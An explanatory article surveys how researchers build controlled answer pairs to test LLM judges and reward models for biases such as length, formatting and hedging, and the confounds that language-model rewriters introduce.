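# Confounds in constructing preference pairs for evaluating language models

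## What is a controlled preference pair, and why is it hard to build?

A controlled preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one property, such as length, formatting, or tone. Researchers use these pairs to test automatic graders of AI-written text. If a grader keeps choosing the longer of two answers that are otherwise alike, length must be the reason. Such pairs are hard to build because almost any edit that lengthens or reformats a text also changes something else about it.

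The grader may be an LLM judge, a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) prompted or trained to score an answer or choose the better of two. It may instead be a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. Developers use that score to pick the best of several candidate answers and to train other language models toward answers that score highly (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026, *BiasReducer*). A reward model that overrates long answers can therefore do more harm than a wrong grade, because a model trained on its scores learns to be long-winded.

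Both graders can handle a preference pair. The judge reads the two answers and picks one. The reward model scores each separately, and the higher score counts as its preference. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, convert the scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(s₁ − s₂)

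Here s₁ and s₂ are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give one half.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that compares judges with human annotators, measured how often twelve judges favored the longer of two ordinary answers. On average they did so in 57% to 74% of comparisons, depending on the breakdown, and in most breakdowns a majority of the judges favored longer answers more than the humans did. This is good evidence that the judges favor something long answers tend to have, but weaker evidence that they favor length itself, because the longer of two independently written answers may also be more thorough or better organized.

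*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as biased when a change in an irrelevant attribute, such as verbosity or tone, systematically shifts its verdicts while the quality of the answers stays fixed. A verdict should depend only on how well each answer does the task. To detect this bias, an evaluator needs answers that differ in the irrelevant attribute but not in quality.

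### Equal-content and style-conflict pairs

An equal-content pair consists of two answers with the same content in different styles. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, one answer to a question about exercise reads "Exercise benefits include better heart health, stronger bones, and improved mood," and the other puts the same three benefits in a numbered list. An unbiased judge should call this a tie. A reward model almost never gives two texts exactly the same score, so an unbiased one should instead show no consistent preference for either style over many such pairs. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measures this preference by subtracting the share of verdicts for one style from the share for the other. A judge that always picks markdown (the notation chatbots use for headings, bullets and bold type) gets +1, one that always picks plain prose gets −1, and an unbiased judge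 gets 0.

In a style-conflict pair, the worse answer has the more attractive style. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the correct answer is only that 0.9 > 0.11, and the wrong answer is "After detailed examination of the decimal values, 0.11 is greater than 0.9." The wrong answer is wordier and sounds more careful, but an unbiased judge should still choose the correct one. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) applies the same logic to existing pairs by padding the worse answer or adding a fake citation to it. Neither change makes the answer better, so the judge's verdict should not change.

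Equal-content pairs have a stricter requirement than style-conflict pairs, because if one version gains a single useful fact, the judge can legitimately prefer it. A style-conflict pair tolerates some drift in content, as long as the worse answer stays worse, but its results are harder to interpret. A judge that picks the wrong decimal may have been swayed by the careful tone, or it may be bad at decimals. Zhou and colleagues call the latter a judgment error and separate it from bias by counting only the pairs that a judge got right before they altered the style. A correct verdict can also hide bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* points out that padding may look thorough or long-winded. A judge with a strong bias against long answers would pass every test in which the padding is on the worse answer, and would look unbiased.

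### The effect an evaluator wants to measure

The evaluator would like to know how much a score would move if the target feature changed and nothing else did. Statisticians call the average of that movement the average treatment effect, a term that comes from medical trials. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, write it for a reward model as

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

X is a prompt drawn at random from some collection. Y(1) is an answer to that prompt with the target feature, and Y(0) is the same answer without the feature, with topic, accuracy, tone and everything else unchanged. R is the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The difference inside the brackets is the feature's effect on the score of one answer, and the expectation, E, averages that effect over the collection. Suppose the feature is length. If one answer scores 2.5 in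 its long version and 2.0 in its short version, and another scores 1.0 and 1.3, the effects of length are +0.5 and −0.3, which average to +0.1.

Such an average depends on the collection it comes from. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, showed judges the same answer with and without a markdown bullet in front. A DeepSeek model chose the bulleted version 43% of the time when the Turkish answer had one or two words, and 81% of the time when it had sixteen or more. Ballı always presented the two versions in the same order, so a preference for one position may have affected these percentages. Even so, a single number can't describe the effect of markdown on this judge.

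The formula needs both Y(1) and Y(0), and normally only one of them exists. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, trace this "fundamental problem of causal inference" to the statistician Paul Holland. A patient either takes the drug or does not, so nobody can observe the same patient's recovery both ways. Likewise, a model that answered a question in 200 words did not also produce a 50-word answer that matches it in every other respect. Unlike doctors, evaluators can run a reward model on any text as often as they like, but they don't have the matching answer to run it on.

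Comparing the average scores of many long answers and many short ones does not get around the gap, as Reber and colleagues explain. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also tend to have more typos, the difference in average score between positive and negative reviews includes the effect of typos, and a reward model whose scores don't depend on sentiment can appear to be strongly affected by it. Such correlations are common in language. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) gives the example of film scripts, where humor tends to come with optimism. The paper distinguishes the natural effect of humor, which includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it, from its isolated effect, the effect of humor alone, which is the kind a controlled pair is meant to measure.

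Medical trials break links of this kind by randomly assigning who gets the drug. An evaluator could likewise randomly choose which prompts carry the instruction "answer at length", but the comparison would then measure the effect of everything the model changes in response to that instruction, which may include more than length. Feder and colleagues point out that randomization does not solve the problem when a treatment has several unrecorded versions with different effects. A response can be longer because it has more examples, more caveats, or more repetition.

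So evaluators manufacture the missing answer. For some features a fixed template will do. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), for example, tests whether judges follow the crowd by attaching a note about what previous reviewers thought, which leaves the answer itself untouched. No such template exists for verbosity or sentiment, and there the same work uses a rewriter, a language model that turns one answer into the other. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) is frank about the compromise: the ideal counterpart of a text is intractable to generate, and a rewrite only approximates it. If ỹ is the rewrite of a short answer y(0), and y(1) is the ideal long version that nobody has, then

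R(x, ỹ) − R(x, y(0)) = [R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))] + ε

The left side is what the evaluator measures. The bracket on the right is the true effect for this answer. The remainder, ε = R(x, ỹ) − R(x, y(1)), is the part of the score that comes from the rewriter's other changes. Reber and colleagues, who define this error, note that nobody can measure it directly because that would require the missing text, y(1). Random errors would average out over many pairs, but rewriters tend to make the same kinds of changes each time, and averaging doesn't remove an error that is always in the same direction.

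### A worked example: the benefits of exercise

Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate length with two answers to the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" The short one reads "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The long one makes roughly the same three points in a single sentence of 41 words, and differs from the short one in at least these ways:

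| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 words | 41 words |
| Types of exercise | none | aerobic exercise such as jogging or cycling; resistance training for the muscles |
| Amount | "regular" | at least 30 minutes daily |
| Stress | exercise reduces it | exercise lowers cortisol, a hormone linked with stress |
| Size of the effect | not stated | "notable", for cortisol |
| Certainty | flat statement | people "may experience" the benefits |
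| Vocabulary | "strengthens muscles" | "muscular fortification" |
| Sentence | begins with its subject | twenty words come before the subject |

Suppose a judge prefers the long answer. It may favor length for its own sake, which is the bias under test. It may instead value the added information, since someone who asks about the benefits of exercise may well want to know how much to do and of what kind, and only the long answer covers this. A judge that chose the long answer for that reason would be judging correctly. The judge may also be responding to the vocabulary. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat jargon as a separate bias with its own pairs, and "muscular fortification" would fit in one of them.

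A preference for the short answer would be no easier to interpret. The judge might be penalizing length, hedging, stiff prose, or the inclusion of a training schedule when the question was about benefits. Even a tie could occur because the judge rewarded the extra facts and penalized the style by the same amount.

The pair is only an illustration. For their measurements, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote each answer twice to offset some of the rewriter's side effects. Still, they told the rewriter to make the answer longer "but change *nothing* else", and adding words to an answer can change more than its length.

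### Where the errors enter

Some of the differences in the table are accidents of rewriting. A more careful rewriter could have changed the length and kept "strengthens muscles" instead of writing "muscular fortification". Such accidents can change scores substantially. In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling without being asked, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When another rewrite restored the opening vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the letter had no visible effect.

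Faults in generated text can also create a false finding. Ballı had a language model write wrong answers to pair with correct ones, under a length cap so tight that the Turkish ones broke off after a couple of words. One judge then appeared to do 32 percentage points worse in Turkish than in English. The result held up in a sample ten times as large, and a controlled experiment seemed to support it, but it disappeared once Ballı raised the cap. Reading the answers exposed the fault, which no statistic computed on the judge's verdicts had done.

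Other differences would remain no matter how skilled the rewriter was. In the exercise pair, adding the jogging, the 30 minutes and the cortisol to the short answer makes it nearly as long as the other. Deleting them from the long answer leaves about 30 words to replace with filler that repeats earlier points or adds no information, which makes the writing worse. Either way, the evaluator has changed quality along with length. The problem is that the feature does not exist apart from the words that express it. This problem is worse for an attribute like helpfulness, where, as Reber and colleagues observe, changing the instruction to the rewriter changes the attribute being studied.

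Even a sound pair can yield a wrong result if the evaluator scores the verdicts incorrectly. Soumik built 50 pairs, each with a base answer and an expansion of it, and at first scored them by position, assuming the answer shown first was always longer. In 16 pairs it was shorter, because the rewriter's "expansion" was sometimes shorter than the original. Under that scoring, a judge that always chose the longer answer would have received (34 − 16)/50 = +0.36 instead of +1. Soumik rescored the verdicts by actual length and found that three of the five judges favored the longer answer, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter answer at −0.12. The paper's list of main claims still reports a negative score for every model, apparently left over from the earlier scoring.

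## How do evaluators produce pairs that differ in one feature?

The easiest way to get a better and a worse answer to the same prompt is to take one from a strong model and one from a weak model, and assume that the strong model's answer is better. RewardBench, an early benchmark for reward models, includes pairs with one answer from GPT-4 Turbo and one from Alpaca 7B, a far smaller model. Each pair takes two model calls and no human labeling. But the method holds only the prompt fixed. The strong model's answer is often longer, tidier and more fluent as well as more accurate, so a judge that can't check facts may still pick it every time.

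Drawing both answers from the same model removes some of these differences. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the evaluator can sample many answers to one prompt and look for a suitable pair. JudgeBench, a set of questions with checkable answers, pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, and RM-Bench also has one model write both answers. The two answers then share a vocabulary and a typical length on average, but one answer in a given pair may still use a different method or add an example. Rarer answers take more samples to find. If one sample in twenty has the right property, the evaluator needs twenty samples on average to get one, and some pairs, such as two answers with the same content and very different lengths, may never turn up.

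### Edits by people

Before language models could rewrite text reliably, researchers paid people to do it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked crowd workers to revise film reviews to reverse the sentiment while changing as little else as possible. They used the resulting "counterfactually augmented data" to train and test classifiers that had come to rely on incidental words. In the same year, Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, for which experts make small edits to existing test examples, usually altering the correct answer. CEBaB (2022) is closer to what an evaluator of judges needs. Its editors changed a restaurant review's opinion of one aspect, such as the food or the noise, and other people then rated each version. The aim was to estimate the average treatment effect of one concept on a model's output.

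A careful editor can keep a text natural and notice side effects that the instructions don't cover. But editors also have habits, and someone told to make a review of the service negative may also make it angrier. The main drawback is that editing takes a lot of skilled time. EvalBiasBench, a set of judge tests that people wrote, has 80 items, while JudgeBiasBench, which Zhou and colleagues built mostly with language models, has about 4,500.

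### Rewrites by a language model

JudgeBiasBench starts from HelpSteer3-Preference, a public collection of answer pairs in which people marked the better answer. Zhou and colleagues drew 500 pairs for each of twelve features. For every feature except length, they drew only pairs in which the worse answer was at most twice as long as the better one, so that length would not distort the other tests. This limit applies to the original answers, so a rewriter that adds citations or concrete details can still make the worse answer longer.

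Seven of the features belong to the writing itself: length, citations, formatting, assertiveness, flattery of the user, emotional tone and concrete detail. To create style-conflict pairs for these features, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers. It was instructed to weaken or remove the feature in the better answer, add it to the worse one, and preserve the rest of the content and structure as far as possible.

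Zhou and colleagues tested the other five features without rewriting the answers. To test for gender and race bias, they put a statement such as "I am a woman" in front of the better answer. To test whether judges follow the crowd, they added a note that most people prefer the worse answer. They also separated the two answers with a phrase about stopping to think, which makes the second look like a correction of the first. To test for position bias, they swapped the order of the answers.

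Editing both answers increases the contrast in style but leaves no original text in the pair. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) edits only the worse answer when it tests length. It prompts GPT-4o to make the text about 50% longer with "redundant phrasing", restated examples and elaborations of existing claims, without adding new facts or arguments. Because only one answer has been rewritten, a judge may react to traces of the rewriting other than length. In a separate test, GPT-4o polishes both answers, one at a time, which roughly preserves their relative style. This test measures whether a judge still finds the better answer when both are well written, not whether it prefers polish.

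A rewrite can also reverse which answer is better. In one case that Zhou and colleagues describe, the user wrote "I want to argue with you." The better answer agreed to a debate and asked for a topic. Rewriting the worse answer to make its formatting more attractive turned it into an informative guide to productive argument, which made it the better answer. To catch such cases, they had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare the answers after the edit, and kept a pair only if its choice matched the original human label. They applied this filter to the seven rewritten features and the two identity features. It removed 1,496 of 4,500 pairs (33%), from 21% for emotional tone to 42% for length.

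The identity features suggest that the rewriter spoiled fewer than a third of the pairs. For these features, the only edit was a short prefix, yet the filter removed 35% of the gender pairs and 41% of the race pairs. A prefix like "I am a woman" can hardly make the better answer worse than the other one that often. In many of these cases, the verifier's judgment probably differed from the human label before the edit, or the prefix changed it. Running the verifier on the unedited pairs too would distinguish between these explanations.

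The filter affects the measurement because it removes pairs whose style misleads the verifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with pairs that the rewriter spoiled. Judges with weaknesses similar to the verifier's will therefore look more robust on the remaining pairs than they would on the full set.

Zhou and colleagues also had two doctoral students check 100 of the surviving rewritten pairs. The students found that the rewrite had succeeded in 95 and that the better answer was still better in 97. This is reassuring for a style-conflict test, which only requires the better answer to stay better. The check is weaker evidence about smaller changes, because a single yes-or-no question covered the presence of the feature, fluency and faithfulness to the original. An equal-content pair would need the finer tests of content preservation that already exist.

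### Judgment errors and judgment biases

Suppose a judge compares two answers to "What is the square root of 36?" One gives 6, and the other gives 7, "because 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36", then correctly defines a square root. If the judge picks 7, it has missed an arithmetic mistake. This is a judgment error rather than a bias, because the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning ability to see how well an answer does the task.

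Zhou and colleagues write the ideal verdict as f(Q), a function of quality alone, and the actual verdict as f(Q, Z, C). Z stands for irrelevant attributes of the answers, such as tone, and C for the context in which the judge sees them. A judge is biased if it responds to Z or C, which is different from making an error about Q.

Earlier work often classed both errors and systematic tendencies as bias. Zhou and colleagues give the square root as an example of fallacy-oversight bias, a category from CALM, an earlier framework for testing judges. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues list "misinformation oversight bias" beside biases toward authority and attractive presentation, but by the newer definition a judge that overlooks misinformation is making an error. Errors and biases can't always be clearly separated. EvalBiasBench has an item about the sentence "I was too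 shy. I just kept the ice there." The wrong answer says that the speaker tried to start a conversation, presumably because of the familiar idiom about breaking the ice. Zhou and colleagues count a judge's preference for this answer as an error, since the judge has misread the sentence. But a judge that favored familiar phrases across many such items would be showing a systematic tendency.

The distinction matters because the two faults have different remedies. A judge that is poor at arithmetic but indifferent to style and a judge that is good at arithmetic but easily swayed by a confident tone might each choose the worse answer in 30 of 100 style-conflict pairs. If a test reported only that number, the two would appear equally biased, yet telling the first judge to ignore tone would not help. A new model that had improved only at arithmetic would also appear less biased on this test.

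JudgeBiasBench therefore runs each judge twice, on the original pair and on the edited one, and reports a bias sensitivity rate (BSR):

BSR = (pairs judged correctly before the edit and wrongly after it) / (pairs judged correctly before the edit)

A judge that gets 400 of 500 original pairs right and then gets 40 of those wrong has a rate of 40/400, or 10%. The rate excludes the 100 pairs it got wrong at the start.

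This excludes many errors but not lucky guesses. A judge that guessed at random would get half of the original pairs right, then get half of those wrong after the edits, for a rate of 50% without any bias. Some of a weak judge's measured bias may therefore be noise, and the verdicts that change from wrong to right roughly indicate how much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong after the edits, and 291 from wrong to right. A preference for the added features would only push verdicts toward the worse answer, so the 291 must have other causes, such as instability in the judge, a dislike of some of the features, or side effects of the rewriting. The same causes presumably account for some of the 384.

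Zhou and colleagues tested eleven LLM judges and seven reward models, all from 2025 or earlier. For each test, the table gives the number of pairs and the bias sensitivity rates (in percent) of three of these models: a large general-purpose model, a small one, and a reward model.

| Feature | Pairs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 291 | 11.2 | 36.2 | 15.5 |
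| Citations | 380 | 3.1 | 20.9 | 3.6 |
| Formatting | 304 | 22.1 | 42.2 | 20.4 |
| Assertiveness | 351 | 5.9 | 23.3 | 6.3 |
| Flattery | 295 | 8.1 | 27.6 | 13.7 |
| Emotional tone | 397 | 5.5 | 12.3 | 4.7 |
| Concrete detail | 362 | 1.7 | 15.9 | 7.9 |
| Gender | 327 | 10.3 | 22.0 | 15.2 |
| Race | 297 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 21.1 |
| Majority opinion | 500 | 19.5 | 31.0 | n/a |
| "Let me think" phrase | 500 | 11.9 | 33.7 | n/a |
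| Position | 500 | 9.6 | 30.0 | n/a |

Over all twelve features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost the smallest share of its correct verdicts, 10.2%, and Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a small model fine-tuned for judging, lost the largest, 42.4%. General-purpose models mostly did better than fine-tuned judges. Some of the losses are too large to be noise. Auto-J-13B, another fine-tuned judge, lost 74% of its correct verdicts on length and 75% on concrete detail, well above what random guessing would produce. Accuracy on the original pairs did not reliably predict robustness. Two reward models that did well on those pairs lost 23% and 27% of their correct verdicts overall.

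The reward models looked especially sensitive to identity, and one of them lost 55% of its correct verdicts on race. This result is confounded because the prefix stating an identity is also an irrelevant sentence at the start of an answer, and a reward model might score any answer with such a sentence lower. Testing a neutral prefix of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from the identity.

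JudgeBiasBench also doesn't distinguish a judge that ignores style from one that dislikes it, the same problem that arises with style-conflict pairs made by padding a worse answer. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on data that included wrong answers with the attractive features deliberately emphasized. Its bias sensitivity rate was 10.8%, against 20.7% for a version trained the same way without those answers. But the model trained with those answers was more accurate on the edited pairs (77.4%) than on the originals (72.1%), whereas a judge that ignored style should do about equally well on both. It most likely learned to treat the features as signs of a wrong answer, which is a new bias that the metric rewards.

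### Fixed rules

For a few features, ordinary code can make the edit. A short program can delete the asterisks and number signs that produce bold type and headings, or repeat a sentence at the end of an answer. The program costs almost nothing to run, makes the same change every time, and changes nothing else. Anyone with the program and the original answers can rebuild the test exactly.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) uses such rules to build pairs without a rewriter or human labels. It damages a copy of a good reference answer and counts the original as the better of the two. KC compares the method to contrast sets, applied to the judge instead of the model under evaluation. Four of the five rules damage the content by cutting off the last sentences, shuffling the sentences, altering numbers, or deleting names. The fifth tests for a bias toward length by repeating sentences, so that the copy is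 longer but no more informative. With ten reference answers per language, five rules, two strengths, and both orders of presentation, a judge gives 200 verdicts per language. KC ran the whole test on a laptop-class machine, with a compressed copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the only judge.

The judge preferred the padded copy in 3 of 40 verdicts in English (7.5%) and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25%), so both rates come from small samples. KC also combines accuracy, consistency across the two orders, and penalties for bias into a reliability score, which was 0.714 in Hindi and 0.550 in Swahili. KC reports this gap as 23 points, but it is 16 points, or 23 percent of the Hindi score.

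The English result seems inconsistent with JudgeBiasBench, where the uncompressed version of the same model lost 36.2% of its correct verdicts on length. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the metrics and prompts differ, but the construction of the pairs probably explains much of the gap. By the formula KC prints, the padding is a single repeated sentence at either strength. A repeated sentence is a conspicuous fault, and few models write that way when they are long-winded. A rewriter produces padding that reads like ordinary prose, and the judge must compare the padded answer with a different answer instead of a near-identical copy. BabelJudge's result is therefore cleaner, but it tests a less realistic kind of length.

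Exact rules can also fail to make the change they are named for. BabelJudge's labels are valid only if every edit makes the answer worse. The number rule can't alter an answer without digits, and an answer of one sentence can't be shuffled. The rule for names looks for capital letters or similar signs, but Hindi and Arabic have no capitals. Unless the program discards such cases, the judge receives two identical texts, one labeled as better. KC's count of 200 verdicts per language is the full grid, with nothing discarded.

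Whether a precise edit leaves the correct judgment unchanged depends on the judge's task. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) uses rules that alter spelling and punctuation but never add, remove or reorder content words. Its judges decide which of two options a response supports, and typos rarely change the answer, although the paper notes that nobody checked each altered response. A judge of writing quality could reasonably score a response lower for the same typos.

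Templates leave the answer itself untouched. Besides the notes about earlier reviewers, *Inside the Unfair Judge* labels an answer as the work of GPT-4 or GPT-2, or adds a statement that someone has carefully revised it. Templates like these are easy to apply at scale, and the paper produced 63,000 altered answers by varying seven features in two directions for each of 4,500 questions. But a template can only add something around the answer, so even citations required a language model to choose where in the text to put them.

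The Judge Reliability Harness, a free toolkit from the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, mixes these approaches. RAND's *Reliability Tests* lists three layout edits that a rule could make: extra blank lines, extra spaces within sentences, and indentation. It also lists paraphrases and longer or shorter versions, which no simple rule could produce. In the experiments reported in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini made the edits, Gemini 3 Pro checked them, and people could accept, correct or reject the results. The reviewers found nothing to correct in the edits to ordinary text, but they had to fix 14 of the 16 edits meant to introduce violations into transcripts of AI agents at work. Expense also kept the tests small, with ten texts each on most benchmarks.

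Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting affect judges' scores more than changes in wording. In one of their benchmarks, PERSUADE, judges score school essays from 1 to 6. Averaged over four judges, the scores matched the expected ones for 35% of essays with extra blank lines, 52.5% with extra spaces and 40% with indentation, compared with 60% of paraphrased essays. But the harness also has judges score unchanged texts repeatedly, and the match rate for unchanged essays was only 37.5%. Two of the three layout edits did better than that, so layout can't explain the low match rates on this benchmark. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the layout edits lowered the match rate from 68% to between 50% and 62%. On FORTRESS, which covers national security and public safety, paraphrasing lowered it more than any layout edit did. Each test used ten texts, so a single text changes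 one judge's result by ten percentage points.

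## What else changes when a language model rewrites an answer?

A language model asked to make an answer longer or friendlier will usually make other changes too. It may correct the spelling, make the tone more formal, add or drop a fact, soften a claim, or replace the writer's phrasing with its own. Most measurements of these changes come from student essays, scientific claims and presentation slides rather than chatbot answers, so the exact percentages may not apply to judge tests. The same kinds of change probably occur in those tests, because evaluators use similar models as rewriters.

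### Length, structure and tone

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked six language models to improve student essays and very short arguments, and left the models free to choose what to change. They then compared each rewrite with its original on 57 measures, from syllable counts to the number of premises. Two of the models wrote barely legible text, so the results come from the other four: OLMo, two sizes of Phi-3, and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

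Although nobody asked them to change the length, the models shortened the essays by between 5% and 37% and lengthened the very short arguments by about 40%. They also chose longer words and merged sentences. Llama 3.1 averaged between three and eight merges per essay but seldom added or deleted a whole sentence.

The number of premises, meaning sentences that give a reason for a claim, fell by 2.5 to 9 per essay. This drop may not mean that the essays give fewer reasons, because two reasons merged into one sentence count as one premise, and the method used to find premises is right only about 77% of the time.

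Huber and Niklaus also read a sample of Llama 3.1's rewrites. The model had added headlines to paragraphs, turned loosely connected points into bullets, and invented extra references in essays that already cited some. Formatting and citations are both target features in JudgeBiasBench, so a model rewriting an answer to add one feature can easily add another.

Two reviewers who did not know which text was which preferred the rewrite 79% of the time, although they agreed on only 66% of the texts. If the rewrite is better, the two texts can't serve as an equal-content pair. But these models had instructions to improve the text, and a rewriter with a narrower task should change less.

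A model told to make only necessary corrections may change an answer almost as much as one told to revise freely. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, from the same collection that Huber and Niklaus used. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the first drafts under several instructions. When told to revise freely, the models used 57–90% more adjectives and 40–60% fewer pronouns. When told to make only necessary corrections, they still used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. Losing so many pronouns makes an essay more formal, because the models remove "I" and "we" first.

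The expert comments that the models received with each draft probably inflate these figures. Some concerned the essay's claims and evidence, so they competed with the instruction to make minimal edits. The comments can't explain everything, though, because emotional vocabulary shifted even more without them.

The two studies disagree about the direction of those shifts. Huber and Niklaus found that Llama 3.1 made 46% of texts clearly less positive and 27% clearly more positive, and that average sentiment fell from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to +1. Abdulhai and colleagues found 37–54% more positive words and 24–38% more negative ones. They counted positive and negative words separately, whereas Huber and Niklaus used a net score. But positive words rose more than negative ones, so a net score would probably have risen too. The rest of the disagreement presumably comes from the models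 and prompts. Evaluators therefore have to measure the tone of a rewriter's output instead of assuming that it is more cheerful.

### Facts and intent

A rewrite can change the meaning much more subtly than by inventing a reference. In *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica*, Tadimeti, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how Microsoft trained a small language model to rephrase text from presentation slides. They first had people rate candidate rewrites. The raters generally accepted a new word order or a synonym, but they strongly penalized a slight change to a fact, a change in what the writer seemed to intend, or an inference that the original did not support. The paper gives no figures for these ratings, so they don't show how often a rewriter makes such changes.

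Before training, Phi Silica turned a remark about a company's record on "obligations" into one about "debts". In another text it changed "A.A.", for Alcoholics Anonymous, to "Al-Anon", a separate organization for the families and friends of alcoholics. Either change would be easy to miss because the new word belongs to the same topic as the old one.

Training raised Phi Silica's average score for avoiding unsupported content from 4.27 to 4.76 on a five-point scale, but GPT-5-Chat both gave the scores and wrote the training examples. One rewrite that Tadimeti and colleagues praise for its vocabulary changes the list "Interchangeable, Not Interchangeable, New for Old, Old for New" to "Exchangeable, Incompatible, Replacement, Upgrade". "Not interchangeable" doesn't mean "incompatible", and "old for new" could describe an upgrade or its opposite. This looks like the kind of shift that the human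 raters penalized.

Larger models make such errors too. One student in the self-driving car collection concluded that "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America is not ready. The edit reversed the comparison, so the reason now contradicts the conclusion. It also removed "perhaps" and added a point about production costs to the previous sentence. A judge of argument quality should give the new version a lower score, and an evaluator who believed that only the grammar had changed would wrongly conclude that the judge penalizes good grammar.

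Slips like these do the most damage in equal-content pairs, as does the extra information that longer rewrites usually carry.

### Hedging

The "perhaps" that Claude Haiku removed is a hedge, a word that limits how strongly the writer commits to a claim. Rewriters both add and remove hedges, which can change what a sentence asserts.

Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, took claims from scientific papers, each paired with a table or figure. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rewrite the claims under various instructions, such as correcting the grammar or adopting a more cautious tone, and always asked it to preserve the meaning. Eleven other models then judged whether the table or figure supported each claim. The paper measured each model's confidence as the share of "supported" answers in ten attempts.

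Cautious rewriting raised this confidence in all eleven models, by 2 to 6 percentage points when the evidence supported the claim and by 2 to 9 when it refuted the claim. Polishing the language never moved a model's average by more than 2.6 points.

The models may have been reacting sensibly, since a vaguer claim is easier to support. The cautious rewrites were meant to change the tone, but they also reduced precision. A typical one changed "46.6%" to "approximately 46.6%". Wu and colleagues removed rewrites that put a hedge before a number or a comparison, and the shift remained, but their filter followed fixed rules and would have missed other kinds of softening.

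Four researchers on the team also compared 282 rewritten claims with the originals. They judged 82% to have the same meaning, so nearly one in five had changed despite the explicit request to preserve it. The figure was lowest, at 75%, for rewrites meant to impress reviewers, and highest, at 90%, for those that only inserted one ornamental word. The researchers often disagreed about which rewrites had changed the meaning.

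Even when a rewrite changes confidence as intended, it can move one version much further from the original than the other. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 produce a confident and a tentative version of each of 504 conference papers, and found that LLM reviewers systematically favored the confident one. The originals had 1.5 hedges per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8, and the tentative versions 13.6, so nearly all of the contrast comes from the added hedging. The reviewers may have been penalizing unusually heavy hedging rather than rewarding confidence. Comparing the rewrites with the original papers would help separate the two effects.

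The tentative versions scored 0.895 and the confident ones 0.965 on an automatic 0-to-1 measure of factual consistency with the original. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues removed hedges and emphatic words, the tentative versions' score rose only to 0.935. Either some hedges remained, or the rewriter had also changed something else.

### Spelling and punctuation

Language models also correct errors when they rewrite a text, as GPT-4o did with the typos in Reber and colleagues' film reviews. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* shows how much such errors can affect a judge's judgments even when no model has rewritten the text.

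The work uses 3,822 model-written responses to questions that invite a stereotype. One question describes two employees on a double shift, one of whom is exhausted by noon, and asks who lacked the stamina, giving only their names. A judge reads each response and marks it as biased if it picks one of the names, or unbiased if it stays neutral. A program then adds typos or removes punctuation, and the judge reads the response again. The test compares each judge's verdict on the altered text with its verdict on the original, so it measures how stable the verdicts are, not whether they are correct.

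The table shows results at the noise level described in the paper as closest to real user text, where each word or punctuation mark has a 30% chance of being altered. The last column, calculated here from the previous two, shows the resulting rise in the share of responses the judge labels biased.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by punctuation noise | Verdicts changed by typos | Neutral to biased (typos) | Biased to neutral (typos) | Rise in measured bias (typos) |
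|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.7% | 1.2% | 31 | 9 | 0.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 30 | 24 | 0.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5% | 4.0% | 112 | 20 | 2.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3% | 10.7% | 240 | 2 | 6.2 points |

Llama-3.1-8B, the oldest of the four, labeled about 2,100 of the clean responses neutral, and adding typos changed roughly one in nine of these verdicts to biased. Almost no verdicts changed from biased to neutral. The paper's explanation is that the judge must take in the whole response to call it neutral, whereas a single surviving fragment can be enough to suggest a name. For GPT-5.4, the changes in the two directions nearly cancel out.

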